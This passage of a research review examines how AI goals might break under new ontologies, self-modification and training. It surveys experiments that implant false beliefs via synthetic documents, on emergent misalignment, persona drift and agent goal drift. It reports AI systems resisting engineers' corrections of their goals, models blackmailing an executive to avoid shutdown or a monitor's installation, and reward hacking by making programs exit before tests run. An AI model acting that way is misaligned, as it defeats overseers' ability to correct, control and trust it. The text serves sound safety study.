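That result is reassuring only while the error in the goal stays small, and a change of ontology can make the error large. For example, de Blanc's method of translating goals could give about half a point to a corridor cell that was worth nothing to the agent's designers. If the error is half a point per step, the formula that earlier gave 0.2 now gives 10, the whole value of the goal.

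Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and many agents would do much better. They assume the agent can change anything about itself at any time and nobody can correct it. Engineers who checked the grid AI every week would have a chance to undo a bad rewrite long before its effects became serious. But the worst case matters to anyone who wants a guarantee, and the guarantee for perfect agents doesn't extend to nearly perfect ones.

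### When the present goal gives no answer

An agent can protect its goal only if the goal gives it a score for each option. The utility function in Everitt and colleagues' model always does, because it scores sequences of actions and sensor readings, so no discovery about what the world consists of can make it undefined. Goals about energy, diamonds or souls could become undefined after such a discovery.

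Suppose the grid AI has adopted an ontology that doesn't include wasted energy, and then finds the command that would make it care about the clock. Its utility function now returns no number for either option, rather than 10 for staying and 3 for changing, so it has no reason to accept or refuse the new goal. Its choice may depend on a detail nobody thought about, such as which option comes first in its list.

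An AI that saw the crisis coming could prepare by choosing how to translate its goal into a new ontology while the old goal still worked. Omohundro predicts that agents will want to clarify their goals, which suggests that some would try. But the most damaging discoveries may be the ones an AI least expects. The AI in Tegmark's example wants to get souls into heaven. If it is certain that souls exist, it expects neuroscience to confirm this, so it has no reason to avoid neuroscience or plan for a world without souls.

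An AI may choose to run an experiment, but it can't choose the result. The reply's second claim therefore doesn't cover a goal that fails because the AI has learned something true.

### Chosen changes that are bad for people

Even when an AI chooses to change itself, it chooses by its current goal, which may not be good for people. Realistic agents protect bad goals as firmly as good ones. Suppose the grid AI has the near-miss goal that led an AI to turn off the heating in a nursing home, and its engineers try to correct its definition of waste. By its current definition, the correction would increase waste, so the AI has the same reason to resist the engineers as it had to reject the clock.

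Everitt and colleagues describe two related problems. First, designers might want an AI to start with a rough version of its goal and refine it by learning from people. If they build this in as a series of changes to its utility function, a realistic agent will prefer to stop learning, because its later versions would do worse by its current goal. Second, an AI has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether its world model is wrong. Trying them usually means giving up some utility, so the AI may choose to rewrite itself to stop exploring, which could leave it stuck with a false world model.

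A proof wouldn't remove these dangers, since it would also refer to the AI's own goal. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. A Gödel machine in such an environment might delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. If careless designers had rewarded a Gödel machine running a power station for pressing one button, it could prove that it should delete everything else it knew about running the station.

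Real models aren't ideal agents of this kind, but in some experiments language models have acted to keep their values when they expected training to change them.

### Changes that no AI chooses

Most of the changes that today's AI systems go through aren't self-modifications at all:

- **Training by the developer.** A company decides when to train a model further, on what data and with what rewards. The training process then adjusts the weights without asking the model.
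- **Accumulated memory.** Some systems save notes from earlier sessions and read them again later. An AI may choose to save a particular note, but it doesn't choose how hundreds of notes together will affect its behaviour.
- **Context.** A model's behaviour depends on the text in front of it, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and the conversation so far. This can change what it does while its weights stay the same, and some models drift in long conversations.

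The first of these matters most for the grid AI, because training in the simulation could have changed its goal without the AI ever considering the change. An AI that would reject the clock if offered the command might still come out of training caring about the clock. It would then use the new goal to judge any proposal to restore the old one.

*Will AI be able to rethink its goals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AIs will probably become able to reinterpret their goals once training continues after release. While a released model's weights stay fixed, it is hard to see how the model could develop a new interpretation of its goal and keep it. If models go on learning, developers will learn less from tests done before release about how the models behave later. In the post's example, an AI that writes advertisements sees many people buy clothes made with child labour through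 its advertisements. It concludes that it shares the responsibility, and it might then launch a cyberattack on the factories.

The post also argues that an AI that can question its goal is less likely to pursue it single-mindedly at everyone's expense. Refusing a harmful request is already a mild way of questioning a goal. But the danger is that nobody controls which goal the AI adopts instead.

### Systems that rewrite their own code or weights

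Some systems now modify themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead of the proof Schmidhuber required, because proving that a change will help is impossible in practice for most changes to an AI.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools and code that controls how it works. A separate program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The separate program then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20% at the start.

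The agents couldn't edit the outer program, and the language model inside them never changed. Some other systems have fewer limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two of them, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

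Other researchers have let models change their own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a new input, such as a text with unfamiliar facts, triggers the change. The model writes a "self-edit", which can contain training examples and training settings, and ordinary training then updates its weights. The researchers taught the model to write useful self-edits by rewarding it when the updated model performed better.

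In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights without training. In each session, the model could read its own graded answers to mathematics problems, write new values into a copy of its weights and test the result. Its task was to reduce its failures without losing accuracy, or to leave the weights alone if no edit worked. In one version, the system also ran a test on problems the model couldn't use in the session, and the model then decided whether to submit the edit. The model chose not to in five of the first eight such sessions. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

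Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The smallest made no edit. The next smallest withdrew its edits after they left it unable to solve anything in its own tests. A model with nine billion weights submitted an edit that its own tests didn't support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. It chose that change in the sense that nothing forced it to submit the edit, but the change failed completely by the standard the researchers had given it.

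In the experiments by Zhang, Zweiger and Fan and their colleagues, events outside the model triggered the rewrites: the outer program selected an agent, a new input arrived, or researchers started a session. People also set the standard for judging each change. Nobody asked these systems to judge a change by a goal of their own, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI would protect such a goal. They do show that an AI can play a large part in changing itself without making the kind of choice Omohundro described.

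A test score could also fail to show a change in an AI's goal. Suppose the grid AI kept every rewrite that improved its forecasts of electricity demand. One of those rewrites might also change what the AI counted as waste, and engineers couldn't detect that from the forecasts. They would need to test the goal separately after each rewrite.

### Whether radical science requires open values

In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, Gillis doubts that a very capable AI could keep its goal fixed at all. The argument starts from the observation that most people cope well when their worldview changes, though a few collapse or join a cult. Gillis thinks they cope because a person doesn't have one exact utility function.

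Someone who learns of a disturbing discovery thinks about it over coffee, again when hungry, and again while imagining what a friend would say. The person is slightly different each time, and each time tries to connect the discovery to things they want at the time. Some attempts fail and others succeed, and they influence each other because they all happen in one brain. The person comes through the crisis with somewhat different values.

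If this is the only way to survive such crises, any mind that does radical science must be open to changes in its values. Gillis applies this to an AI that improves itself fast enough to escape human control. It would have to make pioneering discoveries, such as how proteins fold or how human minds work, and those discoveries would put its goal at risk. An AI that clung to the goal of making paper clips would be too rigid to discover such things, and people could notice its growth and destroy it.

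Gillis admits that this may not be very reassuring, because a paperclip maximiser that became flexible enough to be dangerous might first drift to another goal, possibly a stranger one, and then take over anyway.

The main objection is that beliefs can change while values stay the same. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent's beliefs and utility function are separate, so it can replace its whole theory of physics without changing its utility function. According to Dai, for example, physics students learn quantum mechanics but keep their values in the everyday ontology. One of Gillis's examples has also turned out differently. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, now predicts the shapes of most proteins well enough for biologists to use, and it has no values that could have changed.

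This objection overlooks a way that facts can still bear on values. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) discuss arguments that question whether we should trust our values, given how they evolved. They count these among the best evidence-based arguments for changing one's values. An AI could learn something similar about the origin of its own values. The grid AI might discover that it cares about certain kinds of waste only because a faulty meter gave it the wrong rewards in training.

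Whether that discovery changed the AI's goal would depend on what else it cared about. An agent that judges everything by its present goal would treat the story of the meter as just a fact about the past. An AI that had learned from human writing to want well-founded goals might reconsider. Armstrong argues against assuming that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out the right morality. Similar caution applies here, because intelligence alone doesn't make an agent care where its goal came from.

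Gillis seems right that an AI doing radical science needs some way to reinterpret its goal, but that doesn't mean it has to be willing to replace the goal. An AI that redescribes diamonds in terms of nuclei still has diamonds as its goal. But if the goal involved a concept like waste, and energy were free, the engineers could find it much harder to tell whether the AI had reinterpreted its old goal or adopted a new one.

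## Experiments with false physics, outdated worlds and unfamiliar rules

Researchers have trained language models to believe false laws of physics and then checked what else changed, though no one has put a real AI in a world where machines run without fuel. Others have shifted a model's sense of which century it is, or made a helpful model hostile by training it on one narrow task. Few of these researchers set out to test whether adopting a new ontology makes an AI unpredictable or hostile, so it matters what each experiment measured.

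### A false law of gravity

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a language model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance between two bodies, instead of the square as in Newton's physics. Under this false law, doubling the distance would leave an eighth of the pull instead of a quarter.

A model that really believed the new law would have to revise much of its astronomy. If Earth's year kept its present length, a planet twice as far from the Sun would take four years to orbit it, compared with about 2.8 under Newton's law. Orbits would also be unstable, because the slightest nudge would send a planet spiralling into the Sun or off into space.

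The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, further training on generated texts that treat a chosen claim as true. Wang and colleagues had introduced it earlier in 2025. For each claim, it works like this:

1. The researchers prepare a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. For gravity, this can settle questions such as whether Earth's year changes length.
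2. Another language model thinks of documents that such a world would contain, such as textbooks and news articles, and writes them. It then revises each one to fit the universe context better.
3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. The model learns to predict the text of the whole mixture, much as it did in its original training.

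The model was Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion weights. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, usually one per copy of the model, and sorted them into four grades:

| Grade | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the model's training data |
| Before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
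| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

They also tried implanting a claim by telling the model in its instructions that the claim was true and, separately, by editing the weights that store a particular fact.

### How deep the belief went

A model can repeat a sentence without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues looked for signs of belief that are harder to fake. They began with tasks where the claim mattered but nobody mentioned it. For example, a model that believes bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F should write different code for a smart oven. The models trained on documents usually applied the claims in these tasks, and the new law of gravity even affected their estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.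 However, the models applied egregious claims less consistently in practical tasks.

The researchers then challenged the beliefs. They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim. They also had a second language model argue against the claim for four turns. Most beliefs survived all of these challenges, and some models tried to persuade their opponent of the claim. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions often gave it up.

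Egregious false claims took more training to instill and held up less well. On direct questions, belief in the more plausible false claims was largely established after 10,000 documents, while belief in the egregious ones was still growing at 40,000. Training on more varied documents also strengthened belief. For one egregious claim, the model gave the false answer to 80% of open questions after training on 40,000 different documents, but to 50% after equally long training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

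The model with the new law of gravity was also inconsistent. It used the inverse cube formula to solve physics problems, but correctly called the formula false when the researchers showed it a text that stated the formula and asked for criticism. In another test, the researchers showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was right. The models' belief in the egregious claims was weak in this test too.

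The model seems to have kept Newton's law and learned a second law beside it, using one or the other depending on how the question was worded. This resembles Dai's physics student, except that the student knows when to switch. If an AI running a power grid switched according to how requests were phrased, it could use the right physics for one request and the wrong physics for the next.

Slocum and colleagues looked for belief inside the network using probes, simple classifiers that use a network's internal numbers to predict whether it represents a statement as true or false. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, again with the egregious claims as the main exception. The researchers then built a stricter probe for a smaller model, into which they had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. This probe detected most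 of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

The stricter probe partly relied on features of the network that respond to conspiracy theories and to "what if" questions that defy physics. This may mean that the model stored some false claims similarly to hypotheticals. But the training documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to their style. A detectable difference therefore doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim.

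The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and asked it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text, often words) hardly changed its belief in the claims, and it reversed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In several model families, larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

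### Knowing that the world is fake

Some of the tests by Slocum and colleagues give reason to doubt that an AI in a simulation would keep its old ontology just because it noticed clues that it was in one. The researchers put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked about these documents, the model easily recognised that they were false. Training on them still implanted the claims in the three more plausible grades, and only belief in the egregious claims fell.

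If the engineers kept training the grid AI in the simulation, it might absorb the simulation's facts even if it could explain that its surroundings were simulated, because training adjusts the weights whether or not the model identifies the facts as false. The exception for egregious claims is somewhat reassuring, since "machines need no fuel" contradicts basic physics and is therefore closer to the inverse cube law than to a story about a golfer.

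The researchers did prevent the false beliefs altogether by training a model on conversations whose instructions said that the claim was false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary beliefs. Engineers who want an AI to learn from a strange world without believing in it could try something similar.

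Evidence also weakened implanted beliefs more than argument did. When a model appeared to have run a web search that returned a full account of the true facts, its belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. But a search that returned the false account had a similarly strong effect on models without implanted beliefs, making them more likely to believe the false claim. When the grid AI returned to the city, it might quickly accept either the city's own records or a forged report.

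Slocum and colleagues did not test whether implanting a claim changed a model's values or made it hostile. Their closest test used scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm. When the claim was subtle or about recent events, trained models kept giving the false answer, and did so more often than a model that was only pretending to believe the claim. The trained models could do harm without caring any less about people, like the grid AI when it shuts down the gas-fired power stations.

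The researchers also note that they implanted isolated facts rather than large systems of connected beliefs. The false law of gravity still involves masses, distances and forces, and everything an ordinary goal refers to still exists. The experiment therefore tests how a model takes in a new law, but not what happens when the object of its goal vanishes from its ontology.

### Thousands of false facts in one model

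Training a separate model for every false claim is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build a single model that would believe any claim placed between special markers in its instructions. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 fields, including physics, and wrote documents in which each fact was true. They trained the model on these documents, placing the marked false fact before each one. After training, they gave the model marked false facts it had never seen.

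A fact counted as believed only if the model acted on it without saying that it came from the instructions. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, did this for 9% of simple questions. That rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned a general habit of accepting whatever appeared between the markers.

The researchers also tested how firmly it held on. They asked about a marked false fact, told the model that reliable sources contradicted it, then said they had checked and demanded a correction. A belief counted as held if the model asserted it at the start and still did so after both objections:

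| Model | Conversations in which the false fact survived |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% |
| Trained on documents | 47% |
| Trained on documents, then rewarded for not citing the instructions | 55% |

Models that were each trained on a single fact resisted this pressure better. Egregious facts remained a weak point, as Slocum and colleagues had also found. The reward in the last row also makes the result harder to interpret, because it might teach a model to stop mentioning the instructions without deepening its beliefs.

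Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked inside the network with a tool called a Jacobian lens, which translates the network's intermediate numbers into the words they point towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" often appeared when the original model had just read a marked false fact, but hardly ever when the trained model had. When the researchers put false statements in the instructions without the markers, the trained model did show signs of registering them as false, though these were weaker than in the original model.

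This suggests that a model can learn to treat another world's facts as true inside a boundary and remain more sceptical outside it. The grid AI would need a similar boundary between the simulation and the city, and it might have to find it without markers. Scale may also matter. A larger model, with 27 billion weights, acted on marked facts in about 90% of cases, but its output usually identified their source, so it seems to have been following instructions more than believing the facts.

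The study also found a side effect relevant to ontologies: training a model on one false fact made it more likely to accept other unfamiliar things as real. The researchers asked models whether various things were real, including some they had invented, such as a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.8% chance of being real. Models that had each trained on documents about a single false fact gave them 34%, although the documents had nothing to do with orrenite. The model trained on many marked facts gave them 12%. All the models still recognised real things as real.

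Sutradhar and Roger also measured hostile behaviour. They used a scenario that other researchers had designed, in which a model manages a company's email. The emails show that an executive called Kyle will shut the model down at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. A model with 27 billion weights blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 runs before it was trained on false facts and put through the reward stage, and in 33 of 240 afterwards.

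These results don't show that false facts make a model kinder, because the training also included ordinary questions with the original model's answers, and there was no comparison with a model trained in the same way on true facts alone. The researchers then added facts about the scenario itself. Telling the model between the markers that the company was real made no clear difference. Instructions about goals affected the model's behavior more here than marked facts did. An instruction to put results before ethics raised blackmail from 11 of 60 runs to 23, while stating the same goal as a marked fact resulted in 14.

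### Waking up in another century

Training on documents about gravity mostly changed what the model believed about gravity and its consequences. In *Weird Generalization*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained models on a much narrower subject, outdated names for bird species, and changed their behavior much more broadly. The models acted as if it were the nineteenth century in conversations that had nothing to do with birds. For example, a model asked about major recent inventions might name the electrical telegraph.

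The difference probably comes from what the training data leave open. A document that states the inverse cube law and works out its consequences specifies exactly what the model should change, but a list of old bird names doesn't explain why anyone would use them. A model could learn each name separately, or it could learn to write like someone from the period when they were in use. The second option takes less learning because the model already learned to imitate such writers in its original training. It also changes the model's answers about inventions.

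The telegraph example is evidence of a changed world model, but it doesn't show that the model would harm anyone. A character from 1850 might well hold opinions about women or empire that many people today would find repellent. But a model that held them would be predictable to anyone who had read the period's books, because it would have exchanged one human worldview for another.

A model can also be outdated from the start. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained only on historical text. To check that its training data contained no later text, the researchers gave it descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and measured how well it predicted each one. Its predictions began to worsen around 1913. This test measures knowledge of history, not values. A model like TypewriterLM would also be a poor test of whether a new ontology makes an AI unpredictable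 or hostile. It learned its values and its physics from the same books, so nobody could tell which of its opinions came from its outdated physics.

Narrow training can change political values too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found that training models on politically slanted economics material also shifted their views on subjects outside economics. Putting a few examples of the same material in the prompt instead reproduced most of the shift on economic questions but, for the right-leaning version, little of the shift on other subjects. A quick trial in which an AI only reads about a new world might therefore not show how training on that world would change it.

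### When narrow training made a model hostile

The clearest case of a model becoming hostile came from training on computer code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. They then tested the model's values and hostility with selected questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

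The training examples contained no false physics and didn't change the model's ontology. The insecure code alone wasn't enough to make the model hostile either. In a comparison, models trained on examples where users requested insecure code for a computer security class learned to write the same kind of code without becoming hostile. The deciding factor seems to have been the character implied by the original examples, someone who would secretly harm a person asking for help.

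Later work supports this explanation. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes the effect as a model relying on an existing link between insecure code and broader bad behaviour, for example through a "bad persona". *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that other researchers have found features inside models that correspond to such personas and control the effect. The bird names probably work similarly, but the persona is a Victorian naturalist.

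Whether a false physics makes a model hostile may depend on who believes it in the model's training data. Hardly anyone has ever argued for an inverse cube law of gravity, so it isn't associated with any particular kind of person. But on the internet, the people who promote machines that run without fuel include swindlers and people who think that governments are hiding the truth. A language model trained to believe in such machines might also pick up some of that suspicion. The harm would then come from the idea's association with these people in human writing, and a different false law might cause none.

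Jose and Stastny came closest to testing whether an implanted belief changes a model's values. The belief concerned reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. For example, their model might pass a programming test by making the program exit before the test can check anything. Models that learn to reward hack can become hostile more generally. They hoped to prevent that by first training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find faults in their tests.

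The model seemed to adopt the belief, since it defended reward hacking in debates and approved of its own cheating. The researchers then tested its behavior in three ways, before it had learned to cheat. It behaved as before on two of the tests, but the documents alone had made it behave worse on the third. In that test, a company was about to install a system that could detect hostile intentions in the model, and the model had material it could use for blackmail to stop the installation.

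Next, the researchers trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that rewarded cheating. They then scored each model for misaligned behaviour, with higher scores being worse. Cheating models that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those that had not read them. Models told during training that cheating was acceptable in this case did much better, scoring about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

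So a model could argue for a belief, and seem sincere by every test the researchers had, while later training affected it as though it believed the opposite. Jose and Stastny found that documents could reliably create a new association, for instance between cheating and a particular ethical view, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an old one. A new law of gravity would also have to override an old one. The experiment shows that asking a model what it believes is a poor way to predict what further training will do to it. It doesn't show that false physics would damage a model's values, because a belief about whether cheating is acceptable is already close to a value.

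### Worlds whose rules the model has to find

In all these experiments, someone else chose what the model would come to believe, whereas the grid AI had to work out the physics of its simulation for itself. *NewtonBench* (2025), a benchmark of 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, comes closer to the grid AI's situation. It alters known laws, for example by changing an exponent, and simulates systems that follow the altered versions. A model chooses experiments, sees the results and tries to state the altered law, so it can't pass by reciting the textbook version.

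The designers tested 11 language models. The best could often find a simple altered law, so knowing the real law didn't stop them from accepting a different one. Their success fell steeply when the systems became more complicated or the measurements contained even a little noise. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a formula that fitted well enough.

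That last failure matters for the grid AI. If it settles on a formula too soon, it may return from the simulation with a law that is wrong even there, and trust that law because it fits the data the AI happened to collect. Still, the models treated the altered law as the answer to a problem about an invented system. The benchmark scores whether they find the law, but doesn't test whether they believe it applies outside the task or measure their values.

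ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player into small games with no instructions. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, and drop wrong guesses about the rules when the game contradicts them. But the score measures only whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules. It doesn't show whether the model would apply a game's rules in a real setting such as a power station, or whether its values would stay the same.

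Whether models keep their trained assumptions therefore depends a good deal on how the new ones are introduced. A model will work with an altered law for the length of a task, much as a person learns the rules of a board game. When documents contradict basic science, the model tends to retain the old law and return to it if someone asks for criticism. The largest changes came from training that rewarded a way of behaving and left the model to infer what sort of speaker behaves that way. None of these experiments showed the logic route, in which a model tries out a new physics, finds that its reasoning fails and gives up logic as a result.

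### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here gave a model a false physics and nothing else, then measured whether its values had changed. Slocum and colleagues had the false physics but no test of values. Sutradhar and Roger measured blackmail after training on false facts from many fields at once, and Jose and Stastny measured several kinds of bad conduct after implanting a belief about conduct. The methods to fill this gap already exist, and an experiment could combine them as follows:

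1. **Make several versions of one model.** The first trains on documents about a false physics and the second on documents about real physics, with the same length, style and number. A third learns a false history. If the first and third both change, the cause is probably false documents in general.
2. **Remove any villains.** No document should mention cover-ups, fraud or persecuted geniuses, or describe the physics as shocking. Otherwise, a hostile result might come from the characters in the documents.
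3. **Check that the belief is real.** Each version should use its physics in practical tasks and defend it under pressure. If the model only recites the new law, unchanged values would prove nothing.
4. **Measure values where physics doesn't matter.** The model could answer questions about lying and cruelty, and face the blackmail scenario. The judges shouldn't know which version they are grading.
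5. **Include a version that ought to fail.** A model trained on insecure code should do badly on the same tests. If it doesn't, the tests are too weak to detect a change in the others.

The experiment would need many answers, because hostile ones are usually rare. Suppose the model trained on real physics gives a hostile answer 1% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% at the usual standard of significance, the researchers would need about 770 independent answers from each version. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because Jose and Stastny's results varied considerably between runs of the same training, and researchers can't measure that variation by collecting more answers from a single run.

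A useful experiment would compare two kinds of false physics, such as the inverse cube law, which almost nobody believes, and a world where machines create energy. If only the second made the model hostile, even when the new documents contained no swindlers, the likely cause would be what the model had already read about people who believe in such machines. Engineers could then look for a way to break the link between that belief and hostility. If both made the model hostile, that would be the first direct evidence for the worry about new ontologies.

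A further version could test whether adopting a new ontology changes a model's goals. Before the physics training, researchers would teach the model to run a small simulated power grid without wasting energy, and record a few hundred of its decisions. After training it on a physics in which energy is unlimited, they would give it the same decisions again, some set in the new world and some in the old one. If the model used energy freely in the new world but still conserved it in the old one, it would have kept its goal and updated its facts. If it stopped avoiding waste in both worlds, it would have lost the goal, and if it began to conserve something else instead, it would have replaced the goal.

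Finally, the researchers could retrain the model on real physics until it passed the belief tests, and then repeat every measurement of its values. If its values had changed after it learned the false physics, this would show whether correcting its beliefs about physics was enough to restore them.

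## How likely a break is

No researcher seems to have published a probability that a new ontology would make an AI unpredictable or hostile. Some have judged related questions, either in words or as percentages. Wentworth gives percentages in *Alignment By Default* (2020), which considers whether today's methods might produce an AI with human values without any special effort. Bates also gives percentages in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on the future of AI.

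| Who | Judgement | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | Very unlikely | An AI can't comprehend the world after an ontological crisis |
| A commenter on Armstrong's typology | Overwhelmingly likely | Values that extended well to new situations before a crisis go on doing so |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Unlikely | An advanced AI halts |
| *Alignment By Default* | About 70% | Networks trained to predict end up with a simple internal representation of human values |
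| *Alignment By Default* | About 10% | Such a representation becomes the AI's goal without special effort, in the short term |
| Wentworth in 2024 | 10–20% | His weight on the view that a strong AI's concepts would be alien where it matters |
| Bates | About 1.6% | An out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, by any route |

None of these gives the probability of a break. Armstrong's "very unlikely" applies to an outcome he considers harmless. He gives no estimate for an AI that keeps a distorted copy of its old goal, which he considers more dangerous. LessWrong's entry on ontological crises says that engineers might detect a changed goal and safely fix it, or might miss it until something went wrong, but it doesn't estimate how often either would happen. Bates's 1.6% covers every cause of catastrophe, so by that estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by a new ontology is at most 1.6%.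 That figure may not cover smaller breaks, such as one that blacked out a city for a night.

Wentworth's 70% comes closest, because it is about which concepts an AI would have. He gives a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback would turn the AI's representation of human values into its goal. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, which he rounds to about 10%. The 10–20% is low because feedback only records what people approve of, so an AI that modelled how people give feedback would usually fit the data better than one that modelled what they value.

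The other 90% includes AIs that understand human values perfectly well but pursue something else, with no change of ontology, so it is not the chance of a break. Wentworth later raised the 70% to at least 85%, but the new figure applied to the things people care about, and he was less sure about human values themselves.

### Long conversations and the Assistant

We have no estimate of how likely a break is, but ordinary conversations have sometimes made language models depart from their trained behaviour. Developers train chatbots to play a helpful Assistant, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three models with 27 to 70 billion weights strayed from that character.

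The researchers had each model answer questions as 275 different characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a demon, and recorded the model's internal numbers. They then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the ordinary Assistant. The result is a direction in the model's internal state, which they call the Assistant Axis. An answer's position along this axis shows how closely the model is keeping to the Assistant character.

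The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four fields, with another AI playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same whichever of three AIs played the user. Users typically triggered this shift by describing their distress, pressing the model to reflect on its own workings or demanding to know what its experience felt like.

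The length of a conversation seems to have mattered less than its content. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. So a model could be far from the Assistant after one message and back again after another. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary questions about investing, it was back in the Assistant's range, and when the user then asked about a fake passport, it refused half the time.

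Moving away from the Assistant persona made harmful answers more likely, but not certain. Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations with a role-playing turn and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between distance from the Assistant and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

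Some of the harm was serious. One simulated user became convinced it had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen, and said family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You're touching the edges of something real." Llama 3.3 70B endorsed another simulated user's wish to leave the world behind.

The researchers could prevent much of this by holding the model's internal state near its usual position. In symbols,

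h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where h is the internal state, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is 3 and the limit is 5, the formula adds 2 along the axis. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. This cut harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of general ability.

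### Goal drift in agents

Agents can also lose track of a goal in their instructions during long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models then received news articles and emails favouring the opposite goal. One email, for example, argued that the agent could help pension funds by making more money. None of the messages ordered the agent to change its goal.

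The researchers compared each run under pressure with one without it. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the instructions also called this the agents' "one and only goal" and told them to ignore the other one.

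Some agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profits for a while as a means to cutting emissions, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases scored zero for drift in all 240 runs, including some that began with 64 quarters of pursuing profits, although it sometimes failed to sell stocks it already held.

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drifted because their instructions were far back in the text. They replaced the profit-seeking quarters with one meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled those quarters with examples of the agent answering in gibberish, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier answers. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because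 most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

Newer models resisted direct pressure almost completely. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation to test models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. They then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue that run for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

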